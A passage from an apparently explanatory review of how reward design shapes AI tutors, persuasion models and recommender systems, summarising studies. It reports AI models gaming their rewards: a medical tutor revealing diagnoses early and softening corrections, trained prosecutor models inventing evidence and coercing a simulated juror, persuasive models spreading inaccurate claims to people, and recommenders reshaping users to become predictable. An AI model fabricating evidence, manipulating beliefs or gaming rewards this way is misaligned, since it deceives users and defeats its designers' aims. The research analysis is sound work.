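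The trained tutor also did well with the new simulated student. On a scale from 0 to 1, training raised its score for supporting the student without taking over from 0.60 to 0.96, the highest of any model tested under a plain prompt. But prompting alone achieved much of this improvement, since the untrained model scored 0.90 when the researchers wrote the scoring criteria into its prompt. Leading commercial models with the same prompt were better than the trained tutor at pushing students to reason rigorously (0.79 to 0.92, against 0.67).

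All of these results depend on a student model that doesn't learn the way a person does. The model doesn't change during a conversation and does better afterwards only because it can reread what it wrote, so the test measures how useful the student's messages are as notes. A person can remember a good explanation without writing it down, but the tutor would not be rewarded for that. Training with the tutor's messages hidden during the test could therefore produce tutors that explain too little. Macina and colleagues add that language models lack the emotions and limited working memory of human learners, and that a tutor trained with a single student may adapt to that student's particular mistakes.

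### Revealing the diagnosis early

Tutors outside mathematics have also learned to give away answers. In *ClinTutor-R1*, He, Yang and colleagues (2026) trained a tutor for groups of medical students on simulated ward rounds. In early experiments, the reward depended partly on whether the group reached the right diagnosis. The tutor learned to reveal the diagnosis early, which raised its score but left the students with less evidence to examine and discuss.

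A reward for friendliness instead made the tutor so agreeable that it sometimes softened or skipped corrections when a student drew a dangerous conclusion. He and colleagues do not report how often either behaviour occurred.

The final reward comes from another language model that scores the tutor's own work, and no longer depends on what the students achieve. The scoring covers whether the tutor asks open questions, assesses each student accurately and gives correct medical information, among other things. A serious factual or safety error, or a badly formed response, brings a 15-point penalty that strengths elsewhere cannot offset. Early in training, between 8% and 12% of responses triggered this penalty, and later fewer than 2% did. Without the penalty, the tutor's average score for medical accuracy and safety on one set of cases was 6.92 out of 10 instead of 8.26, while its score for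 teaching strategy barely changed.

Rewarding the tutor for its conduct removes the incentive to reveal the diagnosis just to get the group to the right answer. But the tutor also earns the same reward whether or not its questions teach anyone anything, so the designers have to know in advance what good teaching looks like.

### Mixing learning with engagement

A company may want its tutor to keep students interested as well as teach them. In *Pedagogical Safety in Educational Reinforcement Learning*, Olukola and Rahimi (2026) simulated a Python programming tutor that chose among eight actions, such as explaining, setting an exercise or encouraging the student. They assumed that encouragement taught the student nothing but raised engagement more than any other action.

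| What the reward counted | Encouragement, as a share of actions |
|---|---|
| Engagement only | 25.8% |
| Engagement, mastery and suitability | 32.6% |
| Mastery only | 1.9% |

The second tutor encouraged the most, even though its reward gave mastery a weight of 50% and engagement 30%. These percentages are misleading because the researchers multiplied changes in engagement by 3 and changes in mastery by 100 before applying the weights. At its strongest, encouragement raised engagement by 0.8, which added 0.3 × 3 × 0.8 = 0.72 to the reward. A typical rise in mastery of 0.01 added 0.5 × 100 × 0.01 = 0.50. A designer who wants learning to count for more than engagement has to consider the size of typical rewards as well as the weights.

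The tutor rewarded only for mastery gains avoided empty encouragement, but 67.5% of its actions were explanations and only 9.4% were exercises or challenges. Olukola and Rahimi also tested a tutor with the mixed reward and two added rules. It had to wait until the student had mastered a topic's prerequisites, and it had to keep the average difficulty of its actions above a minimum. That tutor set twice as many exercises and challenges, and its students learned about as much as those of the tutor rewarded only for mastery.

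The researchers decided in advance how much each action would teach, so these results depend on their assumptions. They acknowledge that treating encouragement as worthless is a worst case, because encouragement can keep a struggling student going. The simulation still shows how a reward that combines learning with engagement can favour an action that teaches nothing, if such an action exists.

### Does a correct answer without progress show reward hacking?

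Olukola and Rahimi (2026) also argue, in *MC-CPO*, that this pattern is already visible on real learning platforms. They examined student records from Junyi Academy, a Taiwanese platform, and XES3G5M, a dataset from a Chinese mathematics platform, and counted how often a student answered correctly without a measured rise in mastery. This happened in 26.5% of interactions on Junyi Academy and 3.1% in XES3G5M. They treat such cases as reward hacking, in which a system raises its reward without achieving what its designers wanted.

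But ordinary learning produces many correct answers without a recorded rise. Suppose a platform moves a student up a level after five correct answers in a row. A student who answers every question correctly will rise only on every fifth answer, so the other 80% of correct answers would count as reward hacking. A student revising at the top level can't rise any further, so all of their correct answers would count.

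The large difference between the two platforms probably reflects how Olukola and Rahimi measured mastery. Junyi Academy records when a student moves up or down. XES3G5M does not, so they estimated mastery from the answers themselves, using a moving average that shifts 8% of the way toward each new result. A correct answer raises any estimate below 1 (from 0.50 to 0.54, for example), so almost every correct answer counts as progress, whether or not the student has learned anything. Olukola and Rahimi attribute the difference to the students, who answered correctly 65% of the time on Junyi Academy and 83% of the time in XES3G5M. But a higher share of correct answers creates more chances for a correct answer without progress, so on its own it should have made the rate higher in XES3G5M.

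The measure can also show progress when a student hasn't learned the material. For example, a student who copies five answers from a tutor may move up a level.

Showing reward hacking would require both a better measure of mastery and evidence that the system's training caused the pattern. A convincing study would compare a tutor rewarded for students' correct answers with one trained on a different objective. If the first produced more correct answers without progress, and its students did worse on an independent test, reward hacking would be a good explanation. The two percentages come from past records, with no such comparison. They also rest on about 540,000 interactions, or 2.5% of the 21 million mentioned in the paper's summary.

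The paper's remedy is a tutor that can't offer a topic until the student has mastered its prerequisites, and whose training also limits how often engagement rises without learning. Olukola and Rahimi report that it increased mastery gains by 18.3% with the Junyi Academy data and 54.0% with XES3G5M. The students were simulated, in an environment that takes its topics and prerequisites from the real data. For XES3G5M, the tutor without the remedy has the same reward, costs and reward-hacking score, to the precision reported, as in an earlier experiment on an invented course, so the real data seem to have had little influence on that result.

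### What the human evidence measured

Dinucu-Jianu and colleagues had not tested their tutor with real students, and they recommend doing so before deployment. They also note that a true test of learning would come later and use different problems. Macina and colleagues used records of lessons with real students, but only as starting points. In one test, their tutor wrote a reply partway through a recorded lesson and a model scored it, so no student had to learn from the reply. The tutor's 89% success rate against human teachers therefore measures how good its replies looked to the scoring model, and it comes from a set of lessons that human teachers gave to students simulated by language models.

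He and colleagues let 200 medical students, from junior undergraduates to senior interns, use their tutor through an online demonstration. The students rated the teaching, the user experience and whether they would recommend the tutor. It averaged 8.61 out of 10, slightly ahead of OpenAI's o3 model at 8.42, although students found o3 more pleasant to use. The researchers did not test what the students had learned, and they call for longer trials that would. Such ratings are a poor substitute for an exam, since students in the Turkish trial by Bastani and colleagues overestimated how much a chatbot had helped them.

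## What do AI systems learn when rewarded for changing beliefs?

A tutor's reward includes at least a rough check on the truth, because the test marks wrong answers as wrong. A reward for belief shift has no such check. It is the listener's final probability for an assigned claim minus their initial probability, so an AI that moves a listener from 0.3 to 0.8 receives 0.5 whether the claim is true or false.

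### Rewarding accuracy instead

A designer who knows the right answer can reward the AI for reducing the listener's error. The *Brier score* measures this error as the squared difference between the listener's stated probability and the truth (1 for a true claim, 0 for a false one). If the claim is true, raising the listener's probability from 0.3 to 0.8 cuts the error from 0.49 to 0.04, so the AI's reward is 0.45. If the claim is false, the same change raises the error from 0.09 to 0.64, so the reward is −0.55.

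The two rules also favour different amounts of persuasion. Suppose an AI argues for many claims, 70% of which are true, and can't tell which ones. Its listeners initially give each claim a probability of 0.3. Raising this to 0.7 for every claim reduces their squared error by 0.16 on average. Making them certain of every claim reduces it by only 0.07, because they are then completely wrong about the false ones. A belief-shift reward would be 0.4 for the first result and 0.7 for the second, so it favours overconfidence even when most of the claims are true.

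An accuracy reward requires someone to know the answer, which rules out most questions about what a government should do. It also gives an AI the same 0.45 whether the AI persuades someone of a true claim honestly or with invented evidence.

### Why a rational listener doesn't move on average

A result from economics helps explain where a belief-shift reward comes from. *Bayesian Persuasion* (Kamenica and Gentzkow, 2011) describes a prosecutor who wants a conviction and a judge who wants the right verdict. Both know that 30% of defendants are guilty. The prosecutor decides how to investigate, such as which witnesses to call and which tests to order, but must report the result in full.

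Out of 100 defendants, the prosecutor's best investigation incriminates all 30 who are guilty and 30 of the 70 who are innocent. A judge who knows this will give an incriminated defendant a 0.5 probability of guilt, which is just enough to convict in this model. The judge therefore convicts 60 people while knowing that only 30 of them are guilty.

However, the judge's average belief is still 0.3, since it is 0.5 for 60 defendants and 0 for the other 40. No investigation can change this average, because if a result would make the judge more confident of guilt, its absence must make the judge less confident. The prosecutor gains only because the verdict changes when the belief reaches 0.5. A prosecutor rewarded in proportion to the judge's belief would gain nothing on average from any investigation.

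| What the judge learns | Average belief shift | Convictions per 100 | Average reduction in squared error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| The result of the prosecutor's best investigation | 0 | 60 | 0.06 |
| The whole truth | 0 | 30 | 0.21 |

Rewarding accuracy encourages telling the judge the whole truth, while rewarding convictions encourages the prosecutor's investigation. A reward for shifting beliefs is the same for both.

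Honest argument can still earn a belief-shift reward when the claim is true. If the judge learns the whole truth, belief in guilt rises by 0.7 for each of the 30 guilty defendants and falls by 0.3 for each of the 70 innocent ones. These changes add up to the zero in the table, but an AI assigned only true claims, or free to choose its claims, could earn a good deal by informing people.

If an AI argues for a representative mix of true and false claims and still earns a positive reward on average, at least one of the theory's assumptions must have failed. The listeners may have started out too sceptical, in which case honest evidence corrects them. They may also have failed to allow for evidence the AI left out, or believed evidence it invented. Some may have given the answer that seemed polite. All of these raise the reward in the same way, so training on the reward alone can't favour one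 over another.

*Towards Strategic Persuasion with Language Models* (Cheng and You, 2025) turns the theory into a training method. A language model argues for a claim and earns a reward if the listener's final stance is more favourable than the starting belief would imply. The mathematics requires the listener's beliefs to stay the same on average, but the listener is another language model, and nothing forces its beliefs to meet that condition. Cheng and You had 45 people review 149 conversations and found that the listener mostly updated in a reasonable direction and by a reasonable amount. However, reviewing updates individually doesn't show whether they would average out to zero across true and false claims.

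### The Old Bailey experiment

*Understanding and Reducing Misalignment in Persuasion Optimization* (Wei, Desai and colleagues, 2026) is the most detailed study of how this kind of training affects honesty. It uses 1,221 criminal cases heard at London's Old Bailey between 1674 and 1913. Each case comes with a fixed list of evidence, so an auditor can check whether a prosecutor has made something up.

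One language model plays a prosecutor and gives three speeches to a juror played by another model. After each speech, the juror reports a probability of guilt. The prosecutor's reward is the final probability minus the initial one, plus a small bonus for using the right format. Its instructions include being honest about what it presents. A neutral juror starts at 0.5, while a stubborn juror starts at 0.1 and has instructions to demand decisive, corroborated proof.

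The researchers trained two small models, with 4 billion and 8 billion parameters, on 1,121 of the cases and tested them on the other 100. With the stubborn juror, training raised the average belief shift from 0.49 to 0.86 for the smaller model and from 0.37 to 0.86 for the larger one. The maximum possible shift was 0.9, so the juror ended up almost certain of guilt.

Fabricated claims rose from about one per game to more than six. The auditor, also a language model, counted a claim as fabricated if it introduced a specific fact, such as a person, object or document, that was not in the evidence. In a case about a sailor's stolen clothes, the trained prosecutor cited a nonexistent handwritten note and surveillance video from a pub. It also told the juror that the evidence pushed the probability of guilt "to over 90%". Wei and colleagues classify this as belief coercion because it dictates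 the juror's conclusion.

The smaller model fabricated something in 73% of games after training against the neutral juror, and in nearly all games after training against the stubborn one. The stubborn juror was more sceptical, but only of weak evidence. It was told that the prosecutor might hold evidence back, but that whatever the prosecutor did reveal "is always true". An invented confession therefore worked as well as a real one, and the case files did not always contain a real one. Fabrication would presumably have been much less effective against a juror that could check the evidence list.

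The juror also wasn't rational in the economists' sense. If the starting belief of 0.1 had been well calibrated, a rational juror's average belief would have stayed at 0.1 whatever the prosecutor did, but this juror's rose to 0.96. Some of the increase could reflect honest evidence against defendants the juror had been too ready to presume innocent, but we can't tell how much from the belief shift alone.

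Fabrications also increased in two tasks the models had not trained on, and the larger model's count more than doubled. In one task, a seller persuades a buyer to view a house, and in the other, a nutritionist persuades a patient to change their diet or habits.

Honest methods could work too. Wei and colleagues analysed 8,800 games to see which of 42 persuasion strategies were associated with larger belief shifts, after controlling for the case and the prompt. Misrepresentation, coercion and false information ranked near the top, but so did logical argument and anchoring (giving the juror an early reference point). These are correlations, so they don't establish how much each strategy moved the juror. But they suggest that the models fabricated even though other strategies could have worked. Wei and colleagues think training favoured whichever strategies were easiest to discover.

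### Deception or error?

When a model playing a prosecutor invents a witness, it may be able to identify the claim as false, or it may have lost track of what was in the case file. To distinguish these possibilities, Wei and colleagues collected fabricated claims from before, during and after training, and asked the models whether each was true of the case. They asked once outside the role-play and once during the trial, just before the point where the claim had appeared.

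Claims from later in training were easier to recognise as false, so the fabrications became more blatant. But the trained models were worse than the untrained ones at recognising the same claims, and both did worse when asked mid-trial. Some fabrications were therefore deceptive in the sense that the model could identify them as false, while others look like genuine errors. Even the first group is uncertain, because a model that answers correctly when asked may not have used that knowledge while writing its speech.

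To teach the model to recognise fabrications, the researchers added a second training task in which it judged whether statements matched the evidence. The model became almost perfect at this, yet used about as many forbidden strategies per game as before, which suggests that error was not the main cause. Fabrication was still rewarded as much as before, so the model had no incentive to act on what it recognised.

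### What honesty costs the persuader

When Wei and colleagues listed the permitted and forbidden strategies in the prompt, the untrained models used 6% and 14% fewer forbidden ones. Further training on speeches without forbidden strategies, written by a stronger model, GPT-5.4-mini, brought the reductions to 45% and 16%. Much of this improvement disappeared once the models were rewarded for shifting beliefs. The models sometimes wrote in their reasoning which strategies were forbidden just before using them.

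A penalty in the reward worked for longer. The researchers subtracted 0.3 for each of the 11 forbidden strategies that appeared in a game, and trained for 200 steps.

| Training with the penalty | Forbidden strategies, smaller / larger model | Belief shift, smaller / larger model |
|---|---|---|
| With the list of strategies | −57% / −55% | +27% / +26% |
| With the list and clean speeches | −72% / −61% | +31% / +49% |

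The models became more persuasive, but by much less than in the original runs, which had a plainer prompt and no penalty. In those runs, the belief shift grew by about 76% and 132%. Clean examples made up part of the difference, perhaps because they gave the models honest techniques to build on.

The penalty reduced coercion more than it reduced distortion of the facts. This may be partly because the formula counts each strategy only once per game, so six fabrications incur the same 0.3 penalty as one. A prosecutor still gains by fabricating if it expects its inventions to add more than 0.3 in total to the juror's belief. If each fabricated claim were penalized separately, every additional one would also lower the prosecutor's reward.

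The exact figures are somewhat uncertain. The same model served as juror and auditor, both in training and in the main tests. Human reviewers agreed with 95% of its verdicts on a sample of 30 games, but they saw those verdicts before giving their own, which tends to raise agreement. The sample also covered only untrained models and models trained with the penalty, leaving out those trained on belief shift alone, which had the highest fabrication counts. Still, a rise from one fabrication to six is too large for modest auditing errors to explain, and the balance between persuasion and honesty looked similar with a different model as the juror.

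### Paying for each turn

Wei and colleagues rewarded the whole conversation at once, but Han, Liu and You (2026), in *ToMAP*, reward each turn separately and scale the reward by how far the listener could still move. After each exchange, they ask the listener how much it agrees with the claim and how much it agrees with the opposite, since language models sometimes agree with both. They combine the answers into a score from 0 to 1. When the score rises, the reward is the normalised gain, which is the rise divided by the largest rise still possible. When it falls, they divide the loss by the old score.

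This formula rewards taking risks with some listeners and avoiding them with others. Suppose an argument is equally likely to raise or lower a listener's score by 0.25. With a listener at 0.75, the AI gains 1 or loses 0.33, so it gains 0.33 on average. With a listener at 0.25, it gains 0.33 or loses 1, so it loses 0.33 on average. The average belief shift is zero in both cases. Similarly, if the listener is rational, the AI would gain 0.5 on average by revealing the whole truth to someone at 0.75 but lose 0.5 by revealing it to someone at 0.25, so it would do better to tell the second listener nothing useful.

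The formula also gives a net reward for lowering a listener's belief and then raising it back. A rise from 0.5 to 0.75 adds 0.50 to the reward, while a fall back to 0.5 subtracts only 0.33. But Han and colleagues train each turn on its own reward, so a turn that lowers the belief gets no credit for the later recovery, and the AI has no incentive to learn this strategy.

Their persuaders had only 3 billion parameters. Across three listeners and three sets of topics, one of them moved agreement by 11.8 percentage points before training and 14.6 after training on this reward. With added components that anticipate the listener's objections, it reached 17.5, compared with 12.5 for OpenAI's much larger GPT-4o. Training on the reward without those components made this persuader more persuasive with the listener it had trained with but less persuasive with Microsoft's Phi-4, where its average shift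 fell from about 21 points to 16. A persuader built on another base model improved with all three listeners.

Liu and colleagues also reward each turn, but their reward is simply the listener's belief after the turn minus the belief before it, so the rewards cancel when a belief goes back and forth. They tested this reward, a second reward for the listener's final decision, and combinations of the two on 120 scenarios in areas such as healthcare and personal finance.

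| Reward | Conversations ending in full acceptance |
|---|---|
| Final outcome only | 35.8% |
| Belief change only | 19.2% |
| Both, with belief change at moderate weight | 52.5% |
| Both, with belief change at double that weight | 30.0% |

Belief change is a useful supplement to the reward because the method compares four conversations about the same scenario. If all four end undecided, the final decision doesn't show which was best, but differences in belief change still give the persuader something to learn from. When the reward put too much weight on belief change, the persuader moved the listener's measured belief as far as the best version did but obtained agreement much less often. Each version had a single training run, so the size of these gaps is uncertain.

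Without being told to, the best version asked open questions in about 80% of its opening messages, then moved on to concrete plans and requests for a decision. So an AI rewarded for changing beliefs can learn habits that a good adviser would also have. But Liu and colleagues gave their simulated listeners rules that made them resist pressure and repetition, which presumably helped produce these habits.

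### How much simulated listeners resemble people

All of these persuaders trained on language models playing people. Moore and colleagues tested how well such models imitate how human beliefs change during a conversation. They compared an ordinary model told to play a listener with one that explicitly tracks the listener's beliefs. The second model splits each message into separate arguments and updates a network of related beliefs before writing a reply.

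A language-model judge rated how human the listeners seemed from 0 to 100. Real people averaged 80, the belief-tracking simulated listener 81 and the ordinary simulated listener 65. When the persuader was naive, the ordinary listener moved 0.076 toward the persuader's side, while the belief-tracking listener moved 0.069 away. The choice of listener also changed which leading AI models appeared most persuasive. A system trained on an ordinary simulated listener may therefore learn to exploit gullibility that people don't have.

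### Political persuasion with real people

The best evidence from people is in *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues, 2025). In three experiments, 76,977 adults in the UK rated their agreement with a political statement from 0 to 100, talked with one of 19 language models for an average of nine minutes, and rated their agreement again. The researchers measured persuasion against a control group.

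Hackenburg and colleagues used 56,283 conversations to train a *reward model*, which predicts how much a reply will change someone's belief. The persuading model then wrote at least 12 possible replies at each turn, and the reward model selected the one with the highest predicted effect. With open models from Meta, this added 2.32 percentage points to an average persuasive effect of 7.3 points. The share of accurate claims fell by 2.22 points.

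Honesty fell much less here than in the Old Bailey experiment. One likely reason is that the reward model could only select from replies the persuader already tended to write, whereas Wei and colleagues changed the persuader itself through repeated training. People can also doubt what an AI tells them, but the simulated juror's instructions discouraged doubt.

Accuracy fell more with other changes that made models more persuasive. The March 2025 version of GPT-4o was 3.5 points more persuasive than the August 2024 version, and its share of accurate claims was 12.5 points lower. OpenAI has not published enough to show whether a reward for persuasion, or something like it, caused the difference. Hackenburg and colleagues also identified the most persuasive combinations of model, prompt and training. In those conversations, the AI made an average of 22.1 checkable claims, 29.7% of them inaccurate,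 compared with 5.6 claims and 16.0% across all conversations. That is roughly six or seven inaccurate claims per conversation instead of one.

The amount of information the models gave, rather than the falsehoods in it, may have persuaded people. The models were most persuasive when they supplied a lot of information, and each extra claim was associated with about 0.3 points more persuasion. Once the researchers accounted for the total number of claims, having more inaccurate ones did not help. Telling one model to use fabricated information did not make it more persuasive either, though this was a weak test because the instruction raised the share of inaccurate claims by only 2.5 points. The results fit the idea that the models kept adding claims after they had run out of solid facts. If so, a reward that penalised false claims might reduce persuasiveness less with people than it did with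 the simulated juror.

When the researchers instead trained the open models to imitate about 9,000 of the most persuasive conversations, accuracy rose by 4.9 points and persuasiveness barely changed. The trade-off therefore depends on the training method as well as the goal.

Between 36% and 42% of GPT-4o's immediate effect remained a month later, so most of what an immediate rating would reward did not last.

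### Persuasion outside the survey

Later studies differ on how much this matters in practice. *Artificial intelligence can persuade people to take political actions* (2026) reports sizeable effects on political behaviour as well as on stated attitudes, but the field experiment in *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views* (2026) found little change. Hackenburg and colleagues had expected a gap like this because they doubted that people would keep up long, demanding political conversations with an AI outside a paid survey. A company that rewarded an AI for shifting political views in ordinary use might therefore have a weak training signal. The incentive would be the same, but the system would need many more conversations to learn from it.

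Warnings also seem to help people resist persuasion. In the experiments in *A light-touch AI literacy intervention helps protect against AI political persuasion* (2026), some participants read a general warning before talking with an AI that was trying to change their minds, and one group was also told the AI's specific motives. This fits the economic theory, in which the rational judge avoids being moved on average only by knowing what the prosecutor is doing.

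According to *Evaluating Language Models for Harmful Manipulation* (2026), most research on AI persuasion has focused on public policy and used participants in the US and UK. It is less clear how the results apply to sales chatbots or health advice, where the listener may know less and care more about the outcome.

### When persuasion makes people more accurate

An AI that changes beliefs can also do good. Thomas Costello, Gordon Pennycook and David Rand found that conversations with an AI that argued against conspiracy theories durably reduced people's belief in them. Moore and colleagues cite this work as evidence that the effects of AI persuasion can last for weeks. A before-and-after measure of belief would count these conversations as successful persuasion, and they would also earn a reward for accuracy.

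This doesn't show that belief-shift rewards are safe, because the researchers had chosen which way the AI should argue and had not trained it on how far people's beliefs moved. In another experiment, people took an online quiz with a reward at stake while either another person or Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet tried to persuade them to choose a right or wrong answer. Claude was more persuasive than the human persuaders, who were paid to succeed. People's accuracy rose when Claude argued for right answers and fell when it argued for wrong ones, and a belief-shift reward would have rewarded it in both cases.

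Assigning an AI only true claims to argue for would remove its incentive to spread false conclusions, but it would still get more reward by inventing evidence for them. Someone might give up a conspiracy theory because of a study that doesn't exist. If the reward depended only on the accuracy of that one belief, the AI would receive it in full, even though the person now believes the study is real. To detect this, the designer would have to check the AI's claims or measure what else the person had come to believe.

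## When does a learning system exploit its own effect on people?

Most of the tutors and persuaders described so far trained on one conversation at a time, so they got no reward for leaving a student easier to teach or a listener more trusting the next time. *Hidden Incentives for Auto-induced Distributional Shift* (Krueger, Maharaj and Leike, 2020) showed that a system rewarded only for the present can still learn to change people for later gain, because what it learns also depends on the training method. An early version of the idea appeared in a 2019 workshop paper by Krueger, Maharaj and colleagues, *Misleading meta-objectives and hidden incentives for distributional shift*.

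Their main example is a news recommender whose owner judges it by how accurately it predicts clicks. It can score higher by predicting better, or by making its users easier to predict. Suppose a site has 50 sports fans, whose clicks the recommender predicts correctly 90% of the time, and 50 readers with varied tastes, for whom it is right 50% of the time. Its overall accuracy is 70%. That figure can rise without the recommender getting any better at predicting the readers it started with. If half of the varied readers get annoyed and leave, accuracy rises to 77%. If they all stay but drift toward one subject, so that the recommender predicts 70% of their clicks correctly, accuracy rises to 80%.

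When readers leave, the mix of users changes, which statisticians call *covariate shift*. A narrowing of readers' tastes is a *concept shift*, a change in what each user wants. Either one is an auto-induced distributional shift if the recommender caused it. Such a shift can be welcome, as when a collision warning system makes collisions rarer.

### Present, revealed and pursued incentives

Krueger and colleagues call an incentive for a behaviour *present* if the behaviour would raise the system's score. They call it *revealed* to a learner if, given enough capacity and training, the learner would pick up the behaviour more often than chance, and *hidden* otherwise. The incentive is *pursued* if the learner actually behaves that way.

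On the news site, an incentive to drive readers away exists whenever some readers are easier to predict than others. Training that considers only the current click doesn't expose the recommender to this incentive, but a method that compares several recommenders after weeks of use might. Even then, the recommender might not learn to drive readers away, because working out which articles do so may be too hard or changing readers' tastes may be easier.

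A recommender may therefore leave its users alone for different reasons, and the reason affects whether that behaviour will last. If the recommender has no incentive to change them, the behaviour should survive a change of training method. If the incentive is hidden, a new training method might reveal it. If the recommender is too weak to pursue the incentive, a larger model might succeed.

A recommender may still change people's interests by accident even when its incentive to do so is hidden. Krueger and colleagues often prefer hiding the incentive to giving the system an incentive to keep people as they are, since people should be free to change their minds when they meet a good argument.

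### The prediction test

In realistic settings, it is hard to tell whether an incentive is hidden from a learner or just difficult to pursue. Krueger and colleagues therefore built two tests so simple that the learner should pursue any incentive revealed to it.

In one example, the learner predicts two random numbers, A and B, in every round. Both average 0, and the learner's loss is its squared error, so the best prediction for each is 0. B always has a variance of 1. A is random in some rounds and exactly 0 in others. If the learner's prediction for B is above 0.5, A will be exactly 0 in the next round.

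Predicting slightly more than 0.5 for B adds about 0.25 to the expected squared error now and removes all the randomness from A one round later. If A's variance is also 1, a learner that always predicts 0 has an average total error of 2 per round, while one that always predicts slightly more than 0.5 for B averages about 1.25. The second learner does better because it makes A predictable by predicting B less accurately than it could.

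A learner passes if its prediction for B stays near 0. Ordinary training passes because it adjusts each prediction to reduce only the current round's error, without accounting for the easier round that follows.

### A game against one's past self

The other test is a version of the prisoner's dilemma in which the learner plays against its own previous move. The learner can't see that move, but its reward depends on it.

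| Previous move | Defect now | Cooperate now |
|---|---|---|
| Defected | −0.5 | −1 |
| Cooperated | 0.5 | 0 |

Defecting raises the current round's reward by 0.5, whatever the previous move was, but lowers the next round's reward by 1. A learner that always defects therefore earns −0.5 per round, compared with 0 for one that always cooperates.

The learner's discount factor was set to 0, so it was supposed to care only about the current round, and it passes the test by defecting. Despite its name, cooperation is the failure here, because it means giving up reward now to create a situation that brings more reward later, like showing a reader an unwelcome article today because it will make tomorrow's clicks easier to predict.

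REINFORCE, a standard reinforcement learning method, passed the test. It credits each move only with that round's reward, and the previous move is already fixed by then. Defecting always gives 0.5 more reward in a given round than cooperating, so on average each update pushes the learner toward defecting.

### Adding selection

Krueger and colleagues then added *population-based training*, which automatically tunes many learners as they train in parallel. After a set number of steps, the method replaces the worst 20% with copies of the best 20% and makes small random changes to settings such as the learning rate. Training then continues. The ordinary training is the *inner loop*, and the copying is the *outer loop*.

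With large populations, learners often failed both tests, even though the reward had not changed. The outer loop, like the inner one, seemed to optimize only for immediate reward, since it ranked learners only by their score on the last step before each round of copying.

The payoffs explain how this can happen. A learner that cooperates with probability p in every round has usually cooperated in the round before as well, so its average reward is

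p − 0.5p − 0.5 = −0.5(1 − p).

A learner that cooperates 20% of the time averages −0.4, and one that cooperates 80% of the time averages −0.1. The inner loop pushes every learner toward defecting, but the outer loop copies the learners that happen to cooperate more.

Defectors can't easily take over a cooperative population either. Suppose five learners all cooperate and earn 0, and the outer loop copies the best learner over the worst after every round. If one learner switches to defecting, it earns 0.5 and gets copied. But a defector earns 0.5 only in its first round. After that, its own earlier defection lowers its payoff to −0.5, while the cooperators still earn 0, so copies of cooperators soon replace it.

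Failures were more common with larger populations, which contain more unusual learners to copy, and with more frequent copying. The experiments separated two possible mechanisms. When an outer loop that maximised total reward replaced the copying, learners began to cooperate only if the total covered more than one step, so a longer horizon in the outer loop can reveal the incentive. Population-based training also failed when it copied after every step, which a longer horizon can't explain. In that case, the outer loop seems to have exploited the correlation between a learner's current and previous actions.

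### Q-learning can fail without selection

That correlation can also mislead a learner with no outer loop. *Q-learning* estimates how much reward each action brings and usually chooses the action with the higher estimate. With a discount factor of 0, the estimate for each action is the average reward that came with it.

If both previous moves were equally common, defecting would average 0 and cooperating −0.5. But the learner mostly repeats its previous move, so most of its cooperation follows cooperation and earns 0, while most of its defection follows defection and earns −0.5. When it defects at random after cooperating, it earns 0.5 and may keep defecting for a while, until a run of −0.5s lowers its estimate of defection's value again.

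Q-learning failed in 3 of 5 runs, cooperating roughly 80 to 90% of the time in those three. In a larger set of 30 runs that included the first five, it failed in 10. Some learners were still cooperating at the end of runs of 50,000 steps. However, the failures needed a contrived start, in which the researchers gave the learner one invented memory of defecting and losing 0.5, and set the first round as if it had just cooperated. Without this kind of start, it always learned to defect. The result shows that a discount factor of 0 doesn't guarantee short-sighted behaviour, but it is little evidence of how often the problem would arise in practice.

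### The simulated news service

Krueger and colleagues simulated a news service with ten types of user and ten types of article to see what this could mean for a recommender. At each step, a user arrives, a small neural network recommends an article and the user clicks on something. Users of that type then become more or less loyal to the service, depending on how much the recommended article interests them. They also become more interested in that article's topic.

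The researchers ran 20 trials, each with 20 recommenders, with and without an outer loop that copied the most accurate recommenders every ten steps. With copying, accuracy improved faster, users' interests drifted faster and further, and the mix of users changed faster. After a few hundred steps, a single type of user typically dominated.

Some drift was inevitable because every recommendation in this simulation changes someone. A more accurate recommender might also cause more drift just by showing people what they like, so Krueger and colleagues compared recommenders at the same accuracy. Those trained with copying caused more drift than the others above 60% accuracy, but less below it. The researchers infer that only fairly strong recommenders can exploit the incentive. If so, a test on a weak model could wrongly suggest that a training method is safe.

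The pattern held only when the user types started out about equally common and the mix of users changed faster than their interests. The researchers call the simulation "an extremely crude representation of reality", so it can't show how much drift a real news service would cause.

### Context swapping

Their remedy, *context swapping*, moves each learner to a different copy of the environment at every step. A learner that cooperates then improves the next round for whichever learner takes its place. If the previous occupant cooperates with probability q, a learner's average reward in the game becomes

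q − 0.5p − 0.5.

With swapping, a learner's own cooperation, p, only lowers its reward, so cooperating no longer makes the outer loop more likely to copy it. Swapping brought the results of both tests close to those of ordinary training, although cooperation still reached as much as 20% with ten learners and copying after every step. It also prevented the Q-learning failures.

Swapping recommenders between copies of the news service did not work. All copies began with the same users, but the users soon diverged, so a recommender's predictions could stop fitting when it moved to another copy. Swapping slowed learning when recommenders were not copied, and did not noticeably reduce drift when they were.

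Swapping also works only if the learners differ. Many companies serve nearly all their users with one model. Rotating identical copies of it would change nothing, because each copy would be exposed to the effects of another that behaves the same way.

### The same reward under two training methods

Rewards for change can have this problem too. A reward for the gain within each session doesn't count what students forget between sessions, but whether a tutor learns to exploit that depends on the training method. Suppose tutor A teaches for the long term, and its student's score rises from 0.40 to 0.70 in the first weekly session, then to 0.80, 0.85, 0.88 and 0.90 over the next four. Tutor B crams, and its student's score rises from 0.40 to 0.70 in every session but falls back to 0.40 before the next one.

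A training method that compares conversations with the same student at the same starting point does not favor B, since both tutors score 0.30 in the first session. But if the company tries both for five weeks and keeps the one with the higher average gain per session, it will keep B, which averages 0.30 to A's 0.10. This choice between tutors is an outer loop, and it rewards forgetting, which does not affect the comparison made in training. If the company judged the tutors by total change over the five weeks, it would choose A (0.50 to 0.30).

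The company could make the same mistake the way Q-learning did, without comparing tutors. If training averaged each teaching style's reward over all sessions, regardless of the starting score, cramming would look better because crammed students keep arriving with more to relearn.

### Outer loops at real companies

*Self-Evolving Recommendation System* (Wang, Wu and colleagues, 2026) describes a training process at YouTube with this two-level structure. The inner level trains a ranking model on a stand-in reward calculated from viewing sessions. At the outer level, agents built on Google's Gemini models propose changes to the ranking model, including its reward. They test the best candidates on live traffic and compare them by long-term business measures, which take days or weeks to respond. One new reward added a signal for whether users were actively engaging with the site. It raised the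 main measure by 0.05% across YouTube and by 0.17% on the page where the team tested it.

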